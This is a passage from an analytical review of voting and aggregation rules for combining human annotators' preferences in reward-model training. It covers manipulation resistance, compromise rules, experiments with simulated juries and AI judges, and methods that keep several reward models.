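where constants and logarithmic factors are left out and the second term also depends on how well the labels cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and the second from estimation error. Adding annotators shrinks the first but increases the second. Doubling the number of annotators without increasing the second term takes four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total.

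The first term needs a further condition. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive it by arguing that the median and mean weights converge as the panel grows, provided that extreme weights are rare enough. Rare extremes are not sufficient when opinion is lopsided. If 60% of a population give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 4, the mean is 1, but the median of a large sample will be −1. The method would then minimise the feature, even though maximising it would give the highest average welfare, and more annotators would not help. Here too, the method resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences, even when they report them sincerely.

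### How organised groups fare

These guarantees concern one annotator acting alone. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) studies manipulation by groups. A profile is open to coalitional manipulation if some voters, by misreporting together, can change the winner to one they all prefer. Durand's version of the Bucklin method breaks ties by support, so it is the same as the Majoritarian Compromise with a quota of more than half.

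Durand uses a probability model called Perturbed Culture, in which each voter independently adopts one reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. For each voting rule, he finds a threshold value of θ. As the number of voters grows, the probability that a successful manipulation exists approaches 1 if θ is below the threshold and 0 if it is above. Rules with lower thresholds are therefore more resistant to manipulation.

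For Bucklin with m responses, the threshold is

(m − 2) / (2m − 2).

When θ is above the threshold, the top response in the reference ranking gets more than half of the first places, with θ coming from the voters who adopt that ranking and (1 − θ)/m from the rest. No coalition can take away this majority, because nobody who ranks that response first wants to replace it.

With five responses and θ = 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.375, the top response in the reference ranking has only 44% of first places, so the count moves to rank 2. There the top two responses in the reference ranking are level at 58% each, and in a large electorate chance decides which one wins. If the top response wins, the 35% of voters who prefer the second response can change the result by all ranking their favourite first, the weakest response in second place and the top response last. The second response then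 wins at rank 2 with 68.5%, against 54.5% for the top one. If the second response had won the honest vote, those who prefer the top response could have all ranked it first and given it a majority of first places.

| Rule | Threshold with 3 responses | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranked Pairs and Schulze | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Black's rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
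| Plurality | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Bucklin | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Borda count | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Fewest last places | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ranked Pairs and Schulze always select a Condorcet winner. On this measure, Bucklin is more resistant than the Borda count when there are more than three responses, but less so than plurality voting and many Condorcet methods. Higher quotas would weaken the protection that a shared first choice provides. With five responses and a quota of 80%, the top response is sure to win at rank 1 only if θ is above 0.75.

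Durand also tested the predictions on profiles derived from Netflix ratings and political elections, with 3 to 11 candidates. The thresholds generally predicted which rules were easiest to manipulate, but were less accurate for Bucklin. In the Netflix data, Bucklin was more vulnerable than expected with three candidates and less vulnerable than expected with more. Durand suggests that the model distorts support below first place, since the reference ranking gives its second response an advantage at rank 2, its third an advantage at rank 3, and so on.

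The study doesn't test Majority Judgement or Fallback Bargaining. Its electorates all have at least 1,000 voters, so the thresholds may not hold for panels of five. The thresholds also show only that a successful coalition exists, not that one would form. In the example above, more than a third of the voters would have to coordinate, which is hard for strangers labelling separately but easier for an organised group that makes up much of the panel.

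### Reaching the compromise through a game

A developer could design a game in which self-interested annotators produce the compromise winner, instead of asking them for honest rankings. Economists call this implementing a rule. Whether the Majoritarian Compromise can be implemented depends on the kind of game. Yilmaz and Sertel proved that no game implements it in Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', because the rule lacks a property called Maskin monotonicity. This property requires a winner to keep winning when rankings change, as long as it doesn't fall behind any other response in anyone's ranking.

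The first misreport example shows the failure. Suppose the fifth annotator's true ranking changes from C, B, A to B, C, A. A still ranks below both B and C for that annotator, yet the winner changes from A to B. If a game had an equilibrium that led to A before the change, it would still have one afterwards, even though the rule now requires B, because no annotator would have a new reason to move away from A.

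Yilmaz and Sertel also proved that a game with several stages can succeed if no one is indifferent between responses. The result holds in subgame-perfect equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply from every point in the game onwards, so nobody relies on a threat they wouldn't carry out. In *Compromise by “multimatum”*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) design such a game for two people and a different compromise rule. The players take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose.

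A labelling process based on the Majoritarian Compromise result would require annotators to act in turn and see what others had done. For every prompt, they would also need to know one another's preferences and work out how everyone would respond at later stages. In current practice, most annotators label alone, and the developer collects their labels because nobody knows their preferences yet.

Payments could make the design easier. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, found that games of at most three stages can implement almost any rule if there is at least one private good, such as money. The economics survey describes simpler schemes, such as Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to encourage truthful answers to subjective questions when nobody can check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.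 A payment for honesty must also be worth more to an annotator than the change they could bring about by lying, and a committed campaigner might value that change highly.

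## What experiments and annotation data show

No published study appears to have trained a reward model with the Majoritarian Compromise, Fallback Bargaining, the Median Voting Rule or Majority Judgement. A brief search of research preprints in October 2026 found none, but it did not include the Median Voting Rule by name or cover company websites and news. Developers may also have tried one of these rules without explaining it. Coyne finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for how developers collect and combine annotators' judgements.

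One of the four rules, Majority Judgement, has been used elsewhere in machine learning. *FedMaJ* (2026) applies it to federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. The server builds a trial model for each of several possible weightings of the devices' updates. Selected devices test every trial model on their own data and grade the weightings, and Majority Judgement picks the winner from the grades. This shows that the rule can run inside a training process, but it provides little evidence about people who want different things from a language model, because the voters are devices that measure prediction errors.

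*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) learns a reward from a crowd's conflicting labels, but each label compares only two options, so a compromise rule would reduce to a majority or supermajority vote. The paper recommends replacing majority voting with an algorithm that approximates the most probable correct label, which assumes that a correct label exists. It calls a minority whose labels consistently differ from the majority's a "cartel", even if the only reason is that its members have other goals.

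### Choosing a policy that treats people evenly

Alamdari and colleagues ran the closest experimental test of a compromise rule. Their max-quantile rule is the counterpart of Fallback Bargaining for whole policies, but it uses a threshold q instead of a rank. Each person must like the chosen policy at least as much as a share q of all policies.

To test a value of q, the algorithm calculates the return each person would need, then checks whether any single policy gives everyone that much. If one does, it tries a higher q. Otherwise, it tries a lower one. If several policies meet the highest threshold, it picks the one with the largest total return.

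If every person likes the chosen policy at least as much as a fraction q of all policies, its Borda score is at least a fraction q of the best Borda score. A policy's Borda score here is the sum, over all n people, of the share of policies that each person likes no better than that policy. The chosen policy therefore scores at least nq, and no policy can score more than n.

The same argument applies to a short list of responses, though the guarantee can be weak. In the 100-annotator profile, Fallback Bargaining selects f, which no annotator ranks below fifth out of six. Each annotator gives f at least one of five possible points, so f is guaranteed only a fifth of the best Borda score. It actually has 261 points, two fewer than the Borda winner.

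Alamdari and colleagues compared the rules in a simulation of five warehouses. At each step, a policy can inspect at most one warehouse. An uninspected warehouse can become risky and then have an incident, which harms the parties who care about it. In one set of simulations, five parties each cared about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten parties each cared about a random selection of warehouses.

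The researchers rescaled each party's return to run from 0 for its worst policy to 1 for its best, and the table compares how the parties fared on this scale. The Gini index is 0 when all parties do equally well and rises with inequality. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so it falls towards 0 if any party gets almost nothing.

| Rule | Gini, 5 parties | Nash welfare, 5 parties | Gini, 10 parties | Nash welfare, 10 parties |
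|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (highest total return) | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian (highest return for the worst-off) | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The max-quantile rule treated the parties clearly more evenly than the Borda count when there were ten of them, but with five the difference was about as large as the sampling error. The extra evenness did not raise Nash welfare. With ten parties, Nash welfare was slightly lower than under the Borda count, though the difference was within the sampling error. Plurality voting, which counts only the parties that get their best possible policy, served one party perfectly and ignored almost all the others.

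The poor results for the egalitarian and utilitarian rules need careful interpretation because the researchers multiplied each party's penalties by a random factor. With ten parties, this could make one party's losses 40 times as large as another's. These factors affect both rules but not the rank-based ones, and the rescaling removes them before the comparison. If the larger penalties had reflected a greater stake in the outcome, ignoring them would have been a mistake.

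The simulation also gives every rule the parties' exact reward functions. A developer with preference labels would first have to estimate those functions from the labels, and the experiment doesn't show how well the max-quantile rule works when those estimates contain errors.

### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) is a counterpart to the egalitarian rule in language model training. It models the preferences of different groups of annotators and trains for the group that would do worst. Like Fallback Bargaining, it prioritises the worst-off, but it identifies them by reward instead of rank.

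The difference matters when groups' rewards have different scales. Suppose one group gives responses X, Y and Z rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 10, 20 and 30. The lowest reward is 3 for X, 2 for Y and 1 for Z, so a rule that maximises the lowest reward selects X, the second group's last choice. Fallback Bargaining selects Y, which both groups rank second. Dividing the second group's rewards by ten leaves its ranking unchanged but gives Y the highest minimum, so both rules then select Y.

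Preference labels don't fully determine a group's Bradley–Terry scores. Adding the same number to all of them leaves every predicted choice unchanged but can change which group appears worst off. A developer therefore has to choose a common zero point for comparisons between groups to be meaningful.

Later results have not favoured the approach. In the warehouse simulation, maximising the lowest return produced less even outcomes than the Borda count, for the reason just given. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that annotators can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF by misreporting. Neither result rules out the approach when scales are well chosen and labels are honest. It could then protect a minority whose strong objections a majority quota would ignore.

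### Changing the training loss

A developer can also change the voting rule by changing the loss, without counting votes separately. An and colleagues designed one loss for the Copeland rule and another for the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise choices. In the mortgage example, the five annotators make fifteen pairwise choices in total. Ranking the direct response first, the hedged one second and the referral third contradicts four of these choices, while any ranking with the hedged response first contradicts at least five. The Kemeny rule therefore puts the direct response first, whereas Bradley–Terry fitting puts the hedged one first.

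Write Δ for the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The Kemeny-style loss for one label is

1 / (1 + e^(Δ/τ)),

where τ controls how sharply the loss changes near a tie. With τ = 1, a wrongly ordered pair adds 0.88 if the gap is 2 and almost exactly 1 if the gap is 10. The standard loss would add 2.13 and 10. Limiting the penalty makes the total close to a count of contradicted labels, and the match becomes exact as τ approaches zero.

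The Copeland-style loss is

−tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2)Δ².

The first term rewards a correct order but levels off as the gap grows, at a rate that β controls. The second term keeps the scores finite.

This loss probably does not reproduce the Copeland rule when there are several responses. An and colleagues prove that the best score gap for a single pair has the same sign as the majority margin. They also prove that counting wins among the fitted scores gives a Copeland count of those scores, but this does not show whether the scores match the annotators' majority contests. When the first term is nearly flat away from ties and λ is small, each pair counts in proportion to its majority margin, so a Kemeny ranking minimises the total loss. For instance, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the Copeland rule declares a tie, while this loss favours an order that overrides only the closest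 vote.

The experiments used simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options, with a separate score for each. Some profiles had a consistent order, some had near-ties, and some had cycles. The standard loss missed the Copeland winner in profiles with cycles or near-ties. When An and colleagues mixed groups with different preferences, the Kemeny-style loss always selected the Condorcet winner if there was one, while the standard loss often did not.

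They also report that the standard loss stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even when preferences followed a consistent order. This is surprising because the Borda and Kemeny orders should agree if one set of values determines all the choice probabilities. Part of the difference may therefore come from how the researchers fitted the scores. They did not train a language model or use human labels.

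The same approach can't produce a Majoritarian Compromise if the loss sees only separate pairs, because pair totals can leave the compromise winner undetermined.

### Votes by simulated juries

Freedman tested different voting rules on juries of simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The annotators differed in how much weight they gave to care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman divided each century's annotators into two groups, such as traditionalists and reformists in the 16th, and set the century's typical weights by hand.

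Freedman then generated preference labels from these weights and fitted a reward model for each annotator. The fitted models put 86–91% of response pairs in the right order. Each jury had 30 members and ranked possible answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. She drew each jury 200 times.

When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With ten jurors from each century, this was true for only one of three questions. The next table gives the number of the response that won most often with these mixed juries, and the share of draws in which it won.

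| Question | Plurality | Instant-runoff | Borda count | Copeland rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 (55%) | 6 (67%) | 8 (66%) | 8 (66%) |
| Marriage | 4 (47%) | 4 (41%) | 6 (70%) | 6 (80%) |
| Witchcraft | 3 (63%) | 3 (88%) | 3 (93%) | 3 (81%) |

On the first two questions, plurality and instant-runoff voting selected the response that the 16th-century juries preferred. The 16th-century jurors agreed with one another much more than the others did, so they probably tended to rank the same response first. The Borda count and the Copeland rule selected the favourite of the 20th-century juries, whose values mostly lay between those of the other two centuries. Compromise rules address this kind of disagreement, but the winners alone don't show how much support each response had at each rank.

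Freedman suggests that the choice of voting rule may matter more for diverse juries, but the single-century results complicate this. Rankings within the 20th-century juries were almost as weakly correlated as those within the mixed juries, yet all four rules agreed on every question. The two disagreements in the single-century results both came from 21st-century juries, whose rankings were moderately correlated. Low average correlation therefore poorly predicts whether the rules will disagree, at least on these three questions.

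### Medians and majorities among AI judges

Evaluations that use language models as judges provide much larger samples than the jury experiment. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models advise simulated legal clients. Three other models judge each consultation against a list of requirements, and most scores are the share of requirements that a judge considers met. The benchmark uses the median of the three scores, so one unusually strict or lenient judge can't move the result far.

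The researchers recalculated the scores with means to see how much this choice matters. For whether the model asked the right questions and whether its final memo addressed the right legal issues, about half of the scores changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other measures, 26–31% of the scores did. The researchers give the total as 168,383 three-judge scores, but their counts for each measure add up to 195,451. The largest possible change is one-third, which occurs when two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, or the reverse.

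These figures show that the median and mean often differ, but not which is better. Human legal experts checked 422 individual requirements, and the panel's verdict matched the majority of experts on 95.5% of them. This agreement supports using the panel, but the comparison doesn't test the mean, and its standard is itself a majority vote.

The median of overall scores can also differ from a majority vote on each requirement. Suppose three judges grade an answer on three requirements. The first judge passes requirements 1 and 2, the second passes 1 and 3, and the third passes 2 and 3. Every judge gives an overall score of two-thirds, so the median is two-thirds. Yet two of the three judges pass each requirement, so a majority vote on each would give full marks. A developer whose annotators grade accuracy, tone and caution separately would also have to choose whether to take the median on each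 criterion or the median of the overall scores.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests something closer to a quota. It rewords the instructions to a judge model, combines the resulting scores in several ways and compares each result with human scores. The table shows the correlations on three datasets.

| Combined score | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
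| Average | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score with more than half the votes | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Majority score if there is one, otherwise the average | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Requiring a majority gives no score when the votes are too divided, which removes some of the hardest cases from the comparison. It looks best with those cases missing, but when the average is used for them, it beats plain averaging on only one dataset. A reward model trained only on prompts with a clear majority could look more accurate for the same reason.

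In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), language models rank one another's answers. The Kemeny rule matched human rankings more closely and consistently than the alternatives, including the Borda count and the Copeland rule. Like the test with reworded instructions, this one scores a rule by how well it reproduces a human standard, so it can't show whether the rule is fair to people who disagree.

### How many acceptable responses a single winner leaves out

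Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked Malaysian annotators to judge responses to questions about issues such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three annotators marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. The researchers chose this format because more than one answer can be reasonable. For example, Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, so people may accept different dates for the country's independence.

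The final data contain 321 judgements, each by one annotator on one prompt, covering 107 prompts and 20 people. In 225 of them, the annotator accepted more than one response. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each supported by two or more annotators, so selecting a single winner would leave out at least one of those responses.

On a question about speaking Malay in a private company, for example, all three annotators accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business norms. A forced choice would have marked the second answer as the loser, even for the annotators who found it acceptable.

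Annotators accepted 65% of all the responses they judged. If they had accepted responses independently at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses with majority support, so the 79% figure doesn't show that the annotators shared distinct points of view. Their written reasons are better evidence of that, though Chua and colleagues present only a few examples.

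They also argue that picking one winner distorts which kind of response appears most popular. The first response in each set wins on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, although the second received slightly more acceptances overall than the first. But 44 prompts have a tie for the most accepted response, and the way those ties were broken may explain much of the first response's lead.

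Compromise rules would treat these labels differently. A majority quota with no tie-break would keep every response that at least two of the three annotators accepted. Majority Judgement would give those same responses a median grade of "acceptable", but its tie-break would then favour the ones that all three accepted. A developer who wants to preserve several good answers could therefore lose some that the quota would have kept.

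A reward model can also keep the other answers, because it scores every response and can give two acceptable ones nearly equal scores. Those answers may be lost later, when reinforcement learning amplifies small differences in reward. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so their study doesn't measure this effect. Their sample of 20 people also doesn't show how common such prompts are in Malaysia or elsewhere.

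### What majority labels do to a trained model

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines how annotators' disagreements affect trained models. It uses HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each of 20,148 online posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. In 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

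Annotators also marked the words that led to their decision. When two annotators disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, they often marked similar words, and sometimes exactly the same ones. This overlap makes careless reading a less likely explanation for the disagreement. It doesn't show whether the annotators held different values or understood the word "hate" differently, and the data include no information about their backgrounds.

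The researchers trained three classifiers. The first learned from the majority label. The second learned from the proportion of annotators who chose each label, so a two-to-one split became probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to make a prediction.

| Training labels | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence in wrong answers at the hate/offensive boundary |
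|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| Separate annotators, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of the methods recovers what the majority vote discarded, and that developers should change how they collect labels. The confidence figures support part of this argument. A model trained on majority labels made its mistakes at the disputed boundary with much higher confidence, as might be expected if its labels didn't mark those posts as contested.

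The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because accuracy on a disputed post appears to mean agreement with the majority label. When annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen annotator of the post would match that label only two-thirds of the time. A model that represented the minority well could score worse. Accuracy therefore can't show whether keeping annotators separate represents their views better.

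A median would have changed few of these labels. If the categories are ordered from normal through offensive to hate speech, the median of three labels is the same as the majority label whenever two annotators agree. The rules differ only when all three choose different labels. Then the median is "offensive" and there is no majority. With larger panels or finer scales, the median would differ from the majority label more often. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend a graduated scale of harm, but they have not tested whether it reduces the problem.

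### Keeping several reward models

The third classifier kept its annotators separate during training and then averaged them, which can erase the minority view it had learned. An alternative is to keep several reward models without merging them. Pairwise calibrated rewards, a method proposed in 2025, aims to make the share of reward models that score one response above another equal the share of annotators who prefer it, for every pair of responses.

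In the mortgage example, two reward models are enough to reproduce every vote among the five annotators, which a single Bradley–Terry model can't do. One has a weight of 60% and ranks the direct response first, then the hedged one, then the referral. The other has a weight of 40% and ranks the hedged response first, then the referral, then the direct one.

A small collection of reward models can represent a large population. Suppose each person's preferences fit some reward function, and the developer draws k of these functions at random. If a share p of the population prefers one response to another, the expected squared error in the estimated share is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward functions, the typical error is no more than ten percentage points. In practice the developer must learn the functions from labels, which adds error.

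The method needs only the proportion of annotators on each side of a pair, not their identities or groups. Its developers report better calibration in their experiments, meaning that the collection of models matched the split among annotators more closely. Better calibration doesn't show that the method chooses responses more people would accept, and the experiments don't test any compromise rule.

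Matching the totals for every pair also doesn't guarantee that the individual reward models resemble real annotators, since different sets of rankings can produce the same totals. Under a compromise rule, the reward models could therefore select a different response than the annotators' own rankings would.

Keeping several models also means training and storing them, and the developer still has to decide what each user sees. Picking a reward model at random would give 40% of users the hedged mortgage answer, whether or not they wanted it. Letting users choose a model would avoid this for personal advice, but not when one answer affects many people, as with a public information service or a moderation decision. The developer would then need a voting rule again, to combine the reward models' outputs.
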